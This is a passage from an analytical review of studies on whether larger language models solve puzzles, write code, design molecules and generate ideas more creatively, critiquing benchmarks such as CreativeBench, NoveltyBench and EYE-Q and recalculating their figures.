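Hints help to separate having an idea from carrying it out. Braingle's users or the students wrote a hint for each puzzle. If the models mainly lacked the insight, these hints should have helped a lot. A hint raised Qwen 14B's score from 41.2% to 44.0% in maths and from 22.0% to 27.2% in logic. The 1.5B model's score fell from 17.2% to 15.2% in maths and rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in logic, so the gap between the two models widened slightly in both subjects. Some hints may have left out the crucial idea, but much of the larger model's advantage probably comes from using an idea correctly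 through a long solution.

### Telling brute force from insight

Han and colleagues define a brute-force solution as trying possibilities until one fits, often with more calculation than a person could manage. A creative solution uses a pattern or a new way of seeing the problem to avoid most of that work.

One of their examples concerns two people, Sandy and Sue, who each have at most a million dollars. If Sue gives Sandy a certain amount, they will have equal amounts. If Sandy gives Sue that amount instead, Sue will have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's wealth to the end gives Sandy's wealth. The first two conditions imply that Sandy has 5/7 as much as Sue. With an ordinary prompt, o3 derived this ratio and then tried possible values until one worked.

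When the researchers told it to avoid brute force, o3 wrote Sue's amount as a first digit d followed by a remainder R. If the amount has n digits, Sue has d × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R and Sandy has 10R + d. Setting the second equal to 5/7 of the first gives

R = d × (5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7) / 65

R must be a whole number, and for amounts up to a million this is possible only if n is 6 and d is 5. Sue therefore has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615.

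Han and colleagues gave o3 some labelled examples and asked it whether each solution used brute force. They concluded that larger and more capable models rely on brute force less, but the two Qwen models don't support the claim about size. Their rates were almost the same in maths (36.4% and 37.6%), and in logic the larger model used brute force considerably more often (37.6% against 22.8%). The larger model still used it more often in logic when the prompt penalised brute force (37.2% against 25.6%).

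The trend in the table comes from comparing different families, especially R1 and o3 with the distilled models. DeepSeek V3 has one of the highest rates, although it is far larger than any of the distilled models. DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same base model, but R1's rate is about half of V3's. Longer reasoning could therefore also explain the trend. The sizes of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are not public.

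A solution labeled as free of brute force need not contain an insight. In logic, o3 judged that 77% of the 1.5B model's solutions did not use brute force, yet the model solved only 4% of the puzzles, so at least 73% of its solutions avoided brute force but were wrong. A weak model may avoid brute force simply because it can't complete a search. Counting the puzzles that each model solved without brute force would be more informative.

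All these verdicts also come from one AI judge, which assessed its own solutions as well as those of other models. The researchers' check of 20 answers per model covered correctness but not the brute-force label. They also had o3 and R1 each divide human solutions to the hardest maths puzzles into creative and routine steps. Both found an average of 7.8 steps per solution, but o3 called 2.1 of them creative and R1 called 3.9. Since the judges disagreed so much about what counts as creative, a difference of a few points between models means little.

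### Word searches and picture puzzles

Larger models can also do better on puzzles that need hardly any insight. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on 58 puzzles in which a model has to list valid words using only the permitted letters. The F1 score combines the share of the model's words that are valid with the share of all valid words that it finds. It rose from 0.187 for the 4B Qwen model to 0.343 for the 32B model, an improvement of 83%. On *CreativityBench*, the Qwen3 models of those sizes differed by 38%. The scales are too different for an exact comparison, but a large gain on word puzzles can come from better recall of vocabulary.

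In linguistics olympiad puzzles, the solver has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. *UNVEILING* (2025) tested Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B), Llama 3 (8B, 70B and 405B) and models from other companies on these puzzles, and found that larger models generally did better.

Picture puzzles depend more on seeing the right connection. For *EYE-Q*, Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,343 images that each stand for a hidden word or phrase, such as a cup of tea on a chair for "teacher". The solver has to decide which details matter and then notice the pun, so a literal description of the scene isn't enough. The puzzles are in English, Persian and Arabic, and another set combines English clues with Persian answers.

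The researchers compared three sizes of Qwen3-VL, the branch of Qwen3 that accepts images: 8B, 32B and 235B. On the English puzzles, accuracy rose with size under all four kinds of prompt. It also generally rose on the Persian and mixed-language puzzles, but by less. The improvement on the Arabic puzzles was small and inconsistent.

The largest model remained poor at the task. It solved 10.4% of the English puzzles when given only the number of letters in the answer, and 15.5% when also given a quarter of the letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 42.8% and 51.5% under the same conditions, so the difference between families was much larger than Qwen3-VL's gain from size. On the Arabic puzzles, the 235B model scored between 0% and 4.3% depending on the prompt. There are only 50 of these puzzles, so each correct answer adds about two points. Najar and colleagues take the weak trend in Arabic as a sign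 that capacity isn't the main obstacle, but scores this close to zero could hide a real effect of size.

The 235B model has only 22B active parameters, fewer than the 32B model, but it scores higher. This suggests that total parameters may matter more than active ones on these puzzles, though one pair of models is not enough to be sure.

Each model had up to five attempts at each English puzzle. For the puzzles a model solved, the average number of attempts it needed fell from 8B to 32B and then rose at 235B. Najar and colleagues suggest that the largest model can continue a productive line of reasoning for longer. A simpler explanation is that its later attempts solved some harder puzzles that the smaller models never did, which raised its average. Either way, the largest model benefited from extra attempts. Across the models tested, wrong answers were usually far from the right one in meaning,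 so most failures came from the wrong idea rather than the wrong wording.

### Where current models stand

Many of the models in these comparisons are now old or small. The more recent *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,777 puzzles that hobbyists had posted on the website Puzzling Stack Exchange, including riddles, lateral-thinking problems, ciphers and recreational mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of a set of 255 puzzles without images.

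Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 47.8% with the same reasoning setting. The gap looks like an effect of size, since Opus is the more expensive line, but Anthropic doesn't publish either model's parameter count. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did no better than Sonnet 5, which scored 49.8% under a different setup.

Even the strongest models solved more puzzles when given part of the idea. On 38 puzzles with hints from their authors, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55.3% with the hints and 44.7% without them, a difference of four puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 50.0% of 40 puzzles with hints and 35.0% without them. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the drop without hints came from puzzles that had two or more. All nine models they tested failed on the same 17 of the 255 puzzles.

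## Are the larger model's solutions in code and chemistry new, or only more often correct?

Programming and molecule design can show more than puzzles with one right answer about whether two models would find different solutions, because many different answers may meet the same request and software can check each one. In both fields, larger models in a family generally give more answers that work. But their working code is not clearly more original, and their molecules are often much more repetitive.

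### Forbidding the first idea

*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024) tested models on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website that also stores people's solutions. The researchers asked a model for a program, identified a technique it had used, such as a loop, and asked again with that technique forbidden. Each round of this method, which they called *denial prompting*, pushed the model further from its first idea. Their score, *NeoGauge*, was higher for programs that worked, avoided the forbidden techniques and used techniques missing from the human solutions.

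Llama 3 70B scored far higher than Llama 2 70B, even though both are the same size. That study compared model families more than sizes, and its models are now old.

### Fusing tasks and stacking bans

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to six sizes of Qwen2.5 in *CreativeBench*, which is unrelated to *CreativityBench*, the test of improvised tool use. They used GPT-4.1 to build two larger sets from 196 Python problems.

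The first has 1,308 tasks meant to require combinatorial creativity. For each task, GPT-4.1 merged code from different areas of programming, such as data processing and graph algorithms, into one program. The researchers ran the program, recorded its outputs as tests, and then had GPT-4.1 write a problem that the program would solve. Working backwards guarantees that each task has a solution.

The second set has 551 tasks meant to require exploratory creativity. A model banned the main technique in a working solution, and a solver then had up to three attempts to solve the task without it. Each success added another ban, until the solver failed. An AI judge checked that the code used none of the banned techniques.

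In one of these tasks, the program must print a table converting Fahrenheit to Celsius without loops, the standard formula, formatted printing or an early exit. Qwen2.5 72B replaced the loop with a function that calls itself, and wrote the 5/9 in the formula as 1/3 + 2/9. The first change restructures the program, while the second only writes the same calculation differently.

Another task asks how many hamburgers someone can make with given ingredients, prices and a budget. The usual method is binary search, which tests a number in the middle of a range and then discards half the range. When binary search is banned, the program in the paper calculates a supposed upper limit and is meant to step down from there. Wang and colleagues present this as a creative change of algorithm, but the program is wrong because it ignores leftover ingredients. It calculates the limit as if every extra hamburger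 needed a full set of bought ingredients, so the limit is often too low.

Suppose a hamburger needs one piece of bread, one sausage and one slice of cheese, and each ingredient costs 1. With ten pieces of bread, ten slices of cheese, no sausages and a budget of 3, the right answer is three hamburgers, but the program returns one. Its limit is always affordable, so it never steps down from that limit, which was supposed to be the creative part.

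If that program passed the task's tests, the tests missed an ordinary case. Three computer science students checked 300 tasks from the two sets and judged 89.1% of them valid. That error rate is tolerable for comparing models across hundreds of tasks, but "correct" here means only that a program passed the tests provided.

### How the novelty score works

Wang and colleagues measure the novelty of a program u by its distance from a reference program v:

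N(u, v) = [1 − cos(e_u, e_v)] + [1 − |G(u) ∩ G(v)| / |G(u) ∪ G(v)|]

The first bracket compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model calculates from each program. Programs with similar structure should get similar lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, which makes the distance between them zero. In the second bracket, G(u) is the set of all four-character sequences in program u. The fraction is the number of sequences that both programs contain divided by the number that either contains. The total can range from 0 to 3.

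For a task with bans, the reference is an ordinary solution to the same problem without them. For a fused task, novelty is the average distance from the original programs that went into it. The overall creativity score is then

score = average of (correctness × novelty)

where correctness is 1 if a program passes and 0 if it fails.

The formula is reasonable, but the two kinds of novelty are not comparable. A fused task differs from the problems it combines, so any solution to it will differ from the original programs, even if its method is conventional. The constrained tasks are a better test of whether a model can find another way to solve the same problem.

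Even there, a high score may reflect differently written code rather than a different method. On a sample of fused tasks, programs from different models for the same problem had an average embedding distance of only 0.081. If the constrained tasks are similar, most of their typical novelty of about 0.5 comes from differences in four-character sequences. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by standardising spacing and removing comments before comparing these sequences. Renaming one variable then changes that part of the score by only about 0.015. Their creativity rankings agreed well with experts' rankings on a sample (correlation 0.78).

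### More correct, but not more novel

Wang and colleagues tested the post-trained Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 72B. As size increased, pass@1 rose consistently, while average novelty fell or levelled off. The creativity score still rose, which they attribute mainly to more programs working. They call this pattern "convergence-by-scaling".

Their explanation treats training as compression, in which a model has to fit the patterns of an enormous amount of text into a limited number of parameters. A larger model can store more patterns and find connections between distant subjects, which should help with fused tasks. But it also learns the most common patterns more firmly, so it has more trouble departing from them when a task rules out the usual method. More parameters should therefore help combination more than exploration.

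This is plausible, but the experiments don't test the mechanism directly. The paper cites Gemini 3 Pro as evidence that combination benefits more, because the model improved on fused tasks and declined slightly on constrained ones. But Gemini 3 Pro is from another family, and its size is unknown.

The temperature was also only 0.1, so each model almost always gave its most probable answer. A large model could be capable of unusual solutions that rarely appear at this temperature. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models' answers differ more from common patterns, but measuring this would require many answers to each task at higher temperatures.

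### Separating working programs from failures

Average novelty has a further problem, which is that it includes programs that don't work. Failed programs add nothing to the creativity score, so we can rewrite it as

score = pass@1 × average novelty of working programs

On fused tasks, Qwen2.5 7B has a pass@1 of 9.21% and a score of 0.168. Its working programs therefore have an average novelty of 0.168 / 0.0921, or about 1.82. On constrained tasks, the corresponding calculation is 0.0146 / 0.0411, or about 0.36. The average for failed programs follows by subtraction. The paper gives the same figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, another model of unpublished size:

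| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| **Fused tasks** | | |
| pass@1 | 9.21% | 36.41% |
| Creativity score | 0.168 | 0.509 |
| Average novelty, all programs | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Average novelty, working programs | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| Average novelty, failed programs | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| **Constrained tasks** | | |
| pass@1 | 4.11% | 23.51% |
| Creativity score | 0.0146 | 0.1681 |
| Average novelty, all programs | 0.473 | 0.629 |
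| Average novelty, working programs | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Average novelty, failed programs | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Qwen's average novelty is calculated mostly from broken code, since 91% of its programs failed on fused tasks and 96% on constrained ones. Such an average can be misleading. Wang and colleagues describe a novelty of 0.40 in the temperature table as high, yet the average program from the 7B model scores 0.473 on the constrained tasks.

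The average can also reverse a comparison. Gemini's average novelty is slightly higher than Qwen's on fused tasks, but its working programs are less novel. On constrained tasks, its working programs are twice as novel as Qwen's, a much larger gap than the one between the overall averages. These comparisons are rough because the two models solved different tasks, and Qwen's figure of 0.36 comes from only about 23 working programs per run.

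The paper plots the other Qwen2.5 sizes without printing their values, so a precise calculation is possible only for the 7B model. That model's figures show how average novelty could fall without any convergence. If a larger model solved 30% of the constrained tasks, and its working and failed programs were each exactly as novel as the 7B model's, its average novelty would fall from 0.47 to 0.44 because fewer programs failed. On fused tasks, average novelty would rise from 1.56 to 1.62 under the same assumption, so a decline there would be better evidence that large models write more conventional code.

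### Changing the score without changing the size

Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made almost no difference on fused tasks but clearly helped on constrained ones. They suggest that fusing two areas of programming depends on recalling and combining knowledge, while working around a ban benefits from a structured search. A chain of thought also lets the model detect when its first plan breaks a rule.

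Better prompts can help too. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, to improve the prompt for Qwen2.5 7B. Pass@1 on fused tasks rose from 9.21% to 10.81%, but the creativity score rose only from 0.168 to 0.175, so the average novelty of working programs must have fallen, from 1.82 to 1.62. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same method raised average novelty from 1.40 to 1.55. When a model of fixed size writes correct code more often, that code can therefore become more or less conventional.

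### Asking for a hundred molecules

In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, to design molecules. Most prompts named one property, such as the ability to pass from the blood into the brain. The models replied in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol.

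Each model produced 100 molecules per request in each of five runs, at temperature 1. Software checked whether each one was chemically valid and estimated its properties. The study measured convergent creativity by two shares of the output:

- *validity*, the share that were possible molecules
- *success rate*, the share that were valid and met the request.

It measured divergent creativity among the valid molecules in three ways:

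- *novelty*, the share that did not appear in a reference collection, mainly a set of about 250,000 molecules called ZINC 250K
- *uniqueness*, the share left after removing duplicates
- *diversity*, the average difference in structure between pairs of molecules.

Tao and colleagues also counted the molecules they call "fully creative", meaning those that met the request, were new and did not repeat another in the batch. The table gives averages over four requests, for molecules that reach the brain, are absorbed by the intestine, resemble known drugs, or are easy to make.

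| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 72% | 98% | 76% | 97% |
| Novelty | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Uniqueness | 81% | 23% | 58% | 15% |
| Successful, new and unique | 55.6% | 20.5% | 39.4% | 12.6% |

The larger models met the requests more reliably but produced less than half as many useful new molecules. Novelty hardly changed, so almost all of the decline came from repeated molecules. When asked for molecules that are easy to make, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded every time, but a typical batch of 100 contained only about six different molecules. The 8B model succeeded 86% of the time and produced about 32 different successful, new molecules.

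This rules out the objection that the smaller models were more varied only because they failed more. It doesn't show that models of either size discovered anything valuable. Chemists may already know a molecule that is missing from ZINC 250K, and the study relied on predicted properties without making or testing any molecules in a laboratory.

Tao and colleagues describe a trade-off between meeting constraints and exploring, which also appears in small models trained from scratch. They also found it when model size stayed the same. When they gave GPT-3.5 ten examples of molecules that bind to a particular brain receptor, its success rate rose from 15% to 54%. The share of generated molecules that were successful, new and unique rose only from 15% to 19%, so most of the additional successes were repeats or already known.

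### Why do code and chemistry give different results?

The combined measure rises with size in code but falls in these four chemistry requests. One explanation is that the small models succeeded much less often in code than in chemistry. Qwen2.5 7B solved fewer than one in ten of the coding tasks, so a larger model could gain a lot by writing more working programs. The 8B Llama models already met about three quarters of the chemistry requests, so larger models could gain less from being more reliable, and repeated answers could lower their results more.

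We can test this within chemistry, because the 8B models' success rates varied greatly from one request to another. Some prompts asked for a particular LogP, a number that is higher for molecules that dissolve more readily in fat than in water. A molecule passed if its LogP was within 1 of the target. In this table, each pair of percentages goes from 8B to 70B, and "useful" means successful, new and unique:

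| Request | Llama 3, successful | Llama 3, useful | Llama 3.1, successful | Llama 3.1, useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the brain | 77 → 98 | 67 → 35 | 87 → 97 | 45 → 21 |
| Absorbed by the intestine | 78 → 98 | 59 → 22 | 79 → 100 | 45 → 7 |
| Resembles known drugs | 49 → 95 | 45 → 13 | 50 → 92 | 35 → 17 |
| Easy to make | 85 → 99 | 52 → 12 | 86 → 100 | 32 → 6 |
| LogP of −1 | 42 → 38 | 18 → 15 | 36 → 4 | 13 → 3 |
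| LogP of 1 | 76 → 61 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 93 | 22 → 24 |
| LogP of 3 | 22 → 58 | 21 → 49 | 14 → 68 | 13 → 36 |
| LogP of 5 | 11 → 31 | 11 → 20 | 10 → 14 | 10 → 9 |

The results for a LogP of 3 fit the explanation well. The 8B models rarely succeeded, and the share of useful molecules more than doubled with size in both families. In the first four rows, the 8B models succeeded about half the time or more, and that share fell with size by roughly half or more.

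The results in the other rows are less consistent. For a LogP of 1, Llama 3.1 8B already succeeded 77% of the time, yet the useful share rose slightly with size. For a LogP of −1, the success rate of Llama 3.1 fell from 36% to 4%, a clear case of inverse scaling. Larger models also don't always repeat themselves more, since uniqueness for a LogP of 3 rose with size from 81% to 83% in Llama 3 and from 53% to 63% in Llama 3.1. This may be because a numerical target lacks the few stock answers that a large model returns to for a vague request such as "easy to make".

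When asked for molecules that bind to a particular protein, all four Llama models succeeded less than 4% of the time. The 8B models' molecules were almost all different from each other, but this variety was of little use because nearly all the molecules failed.

Which size is more creative also depends partly on how many solutions each model is asked for. *CreativeBench* takes one program per task, so it doesn't penalize a model that would write the same program every time. The molecule study counts every repeat as a failure. If each Llama model were asked for only one molecule per request, it couldn't repeat itself, and the 70B models would easily beat the 8B models on the first four requests, because they succeed about 97% of the time and nearly all their molecules are new. With a hundred molecules per request, the 8B models win.

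### Repeated attempts at code

Repeated attempts don't always favour the smaller model. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, compared small and large versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on 108 open-ended programming prompts. Each prompt described a program's inputs but not what it should do with them. The models wrote 32 programs for each prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs. The researchers then calculated

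distinct valid programs / 32

The larger models did better by an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.017). Among models trained on human preferences, the difference was even smaller and could easily be due to chance.

So larger models can still score higher than smaller ones when repeats lower the score. But these prompts accept any program that runs, which makes them much easier than the tasks in *CreativeBench*. They test how many different programs a model can write, but not whether it can find several solutions to one hard problem.

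Other results suggest that reliability in chemistry doesn't have to lead to repetition. On the same four requests, GPT-3.5 did better than Llama 3.1 8B on both measures: it succeeded 87% of the time, and 51% of its molecules were successful, new and unique. Training also matters, since the share of successful, new and unique molecules fell from 55.6% for Llama 3 8B to 39.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size.

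A higher temperature might also help the larger models. Tao and colleagues varied the temperature only for Llama 3 8B, on the request for molecules that are easy to make. Its success rate was highest at around 1 and fell at 1.25 and above, while uniqueness kept rising until 1.25. Llama 3 70B succeeded 99% of the time on that request at temperature 1, so it could trade some reliability for more variety and still usually succeed.

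Smaller models do better for the computation they use in both fields. Llama 3 8B produced 2.7 times as many useful molecules per hundred on the four requests as the 70B model, with about a ninth of the computation per token. In code, the larger models' advantage is far too small to make up for their size, and Shypula and colleagues found that models with as few as 500 million parameters were often the most efficient per parameter. That result is for 32 programs per prompt, and a small model might run out of different programs sooner if asked for more.

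## Do larger models offer more varied ideas?

When asked for a joke, a story or a name for a horse, larger models trained to follow instructions usually give less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family, as most of the Llama models did with molecules. Larger base models tend to give more varied answers, so post-training probably causes most of the narrowing. It also seems to narrow the answers of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

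### Ten answers to one request

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 1,100 open-ended prompts. They wrote 100 of the prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1, without seeing its earlier answers. The benchmark compares a model's answers only with each other, so it measures diversity rather than novelty.

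The researchers sorted each set of ten answers into classes. Two answers belong to the same class if a user who has seen one would gain little from the other, so retelling a story with new character names doesn't count as a new answer. They labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgment. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100 pairs, so the class counts are approximate.

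These are the results for the two families with published sizes. The middle column combines variety with quality, as explained below.

| Model | Cumulative utility | Different answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
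| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B gave the most varied answers of all 20 models. The Llama models come from several versions, but the 8B and 405B are both Llama 3.1, and the number of different answers fell from 5.24 for the 8B to 3.20 for the 405B. Variety didn't fall with every increase in size, since the 70B model gave less varied answers than the 405B. GPT-4o gave slightly more varied answers than GPT-4o mini (2.88 against 2.65), although OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes.

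GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published answers about the best car to get in 2023, while eight of the researchers each named a different car. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user asking about cars may want a consistent recommendation. Giving similar answers is more clearly a fault when someone asks for a riddle.

### Why a better first answer can lose

*Cumulative utility* estimates how much a user gains from a series of answers. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, called their patience. For k answers,

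utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, as rated by a scoring model. Answers that repeat an earlier class count as zero. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8, which gives the first of ten answers a weight of 22%, the second 18% and the tenth 3%.

Suppose a large model gives ten answers that all rate 9, but only the first, fourth and eighth are new. A small model's ten answers all rate 6, and the first, second, third, fifth, seventh and ninth are new. For someone who reads only one answer, the large model is better, scoring 9 against 6. Over all ten answers, counting only the new ones and giving later answers less weight, the large model scores 9 × (0.224 + 0.115 + 0.047), or about 3.5, and the small one scores about 4.4.

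The Gemma and Llama models followed this pattern. The larger ones did better when only one answer counted, but their utility fell faster as patience increased. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.87, not much more than the 2.2 a model would get by repeating one perfect answer ten times. Llama 3.2 1B had the most varied answers in its family but the lowest utility, because many of its answers were poor. The 8B model had the highest utility of the Llama models.

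A medium or small model can also score highest when the prompt asks for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models from four families for as many valid answers as possible and scored 50 answers to each question. The score was the total quality of the different answers, divided by the highest possible total. None of the four models with 27B parameters or more came first on any of the three question sets. Llama 3.1 8B came first on simple questions with a fixed set of answers, Qwen3 14B on *NoveltyBench*'s handwritten prompts, and OLMo 2 1B on the prompts from real users.

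Size is still a weak guide for choosing a model. On the real users' prompts, OLMo 2 1B scored 23.8% of the maximum, while choosing the best of the 18 models for each prompt would have raised the score to 33.0%.

The smallest models can also seem to offer more varied ideas than they do. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which made their answers look less alike.

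### Ten words tied to a cue

The *Divergent Association Task* asks for ten unlike nouns, and random words outscored every model on it. Nakajima and colleagues found another weakness in the task when they named it in the prompt and told the models to maximise their score. Most model families then scored higher, so familiarity with the test probably helps too.

Their replacement, the *Conditional Divergent Association Task*, adds a cue word. The model has to name ten nouns that are as different as possible from each other but all associated with the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "harmony", "coalition" and "fragmentation". There are 539 cues, and a program scores the first seven valid words for each, using embeddings:

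novelty = average of 100 × [1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)] over all pairs of words

appropriateness = average of 100 × [1 + cos(c, wᵢ)] over all words

Here c is the cue and the w's are the model's words. A model qualifies only if its words are clearly more appropriate than random nouns. All the models qualified, so each model's final score was its novelty.

Smaller models generally chose more novel words, while larger ones chose words closer to the cue. Part of this trade-off follows from the formulas. Suppose every word has a cosine of a with the cue and the words have nothing else in common. Then any two words have a cosine of a², so novelty is 100 × (1 − a²). As a rises from 0.3 to 0.5, appropriateness rises from 130 to 150 and novelty falls from 91 to 75. A larger model may therefore score lower because it follows the instruction about the cue more closely, since extra appropriateness doesn't raise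 its score once it has qualified.

Nakajima and colleagues also drew a line between the average scores of random nouns and those of the most obvious associations, then measured how far each model scored above it. This measure counts both novelty and appropriateness, and the results were mixed, with a slight advantage for the larger models. So the larger models balanced the two qualities differently, but there is little sign that they were worse overall.

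The evidence about size is also indirect. The study sorted its 15 models into basic, middle and advanced tiers, and most of the models have no published size. Only Llama 3.1 8B and 70B allow a clean comparison of size within one family. The models ranked almost the same under three ways of calculating the embeddings, but very differently under a fourth.

### Novelty compared with the training text

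A larger model's answers could resemble each other and still be further from anything it has read. Developers have published the training text of a few families, which makes it possible to check. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Memorization* for two sizes of OLMo and two of Pythia. They defined novelty as

novelty = 2OQ / (O + Q)

where O, for originality, is the share of sequences of n consecutive words in an output that don't appear in the training text. Q is the output's quality, which GPT-4o rated and the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. This type of average, the harmonic mean, is low if either part is low. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18.

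The base models each gave one answer to 250 prompts in each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry and solving a *MacGyver* problem. These are the average novelty scores for sequences of six words, calculated from the published differences from human text:

| | OLMo 1B | OLMo 7B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
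| Poetry | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Tool use | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The larger model's outputs were more novel in four of the six comparisons. Padmakumar and colleagues' table shows OLMo 7B behind OLMo 1B on poetry for sequences of six words, although they state that the larger model beat the smaller one on every task and sequence length. In Pythia, the best tenth of poetry outputs was not more novel for the larger model, although they state that the best tenth always was.

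Most of the larger models' advantage came from quality. From OLMo 1B to 7B, quality in tool use rose from 0.28 to 0.46, while originality rose only from 0.74 to 0.75. The study collected one answer per prompt, so it couldn't detect repetition, and its results don't conflict with those of *NoveltyBench*. A model that always gave the same good answer, such as clamping the skimmer in the tongs, would do well in this study and badly in *NoveltyBench*.

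Matching sequences of words also misses paraphrases. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) instead compared the meaning of models' outputs with that of their training text. They tested two sizes of SmolLM and SmolLM2, both families of very small models. For each output, a program found the 100 most similar passages in the training text, compared them with the output piece by piece and kept the highest similarity score for each piece. The researchers then divided these scores by the typical score for human-written text.

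The smaller SmolLM2 model did better in this comparison. The 360M model's outputs were further from the training text than the 1.7B model's, even though the researchers kept only correct answers in mathematics and factual questions. The older SmolLM family showed no clear difference. The samples were sometimes small and unequal. In maths, the 360M base model gave 40 correct answers and the 1.7B base model gave 394, so the models were partly compared on different questions.

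Both studies found that post-training made outputs more novel relative to the training text, but that isn't always an improvement. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the post-trained SmolLM2 1.7B warned that it can block the digestive system. This answer was far from the training text and counted as correct, although the reference answer was that the gum passes through.

### Before and after post-training

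If post-training causes the narrowing, base models should not become less varied as they grow. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, using base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 72B) and Llama 3 (1B to 70B). Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, including the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers measured how much the labels varied.

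In both families, variety increased with size in the base models but decreased in the post-trained ones. This is the most direct evidence that size alone doesn't narrow a model's ideas. But it comes from one story prompt, and the measure doesn't account for the quality of the stories. The post-training may also have differed between sizes, especially in Llama, where Meta made the 1B and 3B models partly by distillation.

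Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to the example answers used in post-training. These answers cover fewer topics and styles than the text a base model learns from, and larger models imitate them more closely. Among the researchers' own models, those that predicted the example answers better also wrote less varied stories. When they restricted the training stories to 5 topics instead of 48, the model's output also covered fewer topics.

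They also tried to separate the good effects of post-training from the bad. During text prediction, their models learned to write short tags, such as a topic or a location, before each passage. In post-training, the models practised writing answers that fit the tags, but the researchers didn't train them on which tags to choose. The table gives the variety of the resulting stories:

| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
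|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary post-training | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After post-training with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

At 2.5B, the tags prevented about 85% of the loss of variety and hardly changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Post-training therefore does not have to narrow a model's output. However, the three models were about equally varied after ordinary post-training, so variety did not decline with size over this smaller range as it did in the released families.

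A study of a single size shows which part of post-training does the damage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through each stage. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average difference in meaning. Each figure is a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Training stage | Reasoning version | Ordinary version |
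|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| **Diversity left at the end** | **38** | **34** |

The reasoning version was trained to imitate answers from only two other models, which probably explains its large early loss of variety. The ordinary version started from that narrowed model, but training on examples from more sources restored some of the variety. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Such large changes at a fixed size support the view that post-training matters more than size. Two sizes of one family can therefore differ in variety just because their developer trained them on different examples.

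Base models, which are trained only to predict text, also write less varied text than people do. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares human text with base models' continuations. OLMo 3 7B's continuations were 12% less diverse than the human text when a program sampled directly from the model's probabilities, and 33% less diverse when it always took the most probable token. The gap was also substantial for Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, so a larger base model doesn't automatically recover the full range of its training text.

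### How much of the lost variety was worth having?

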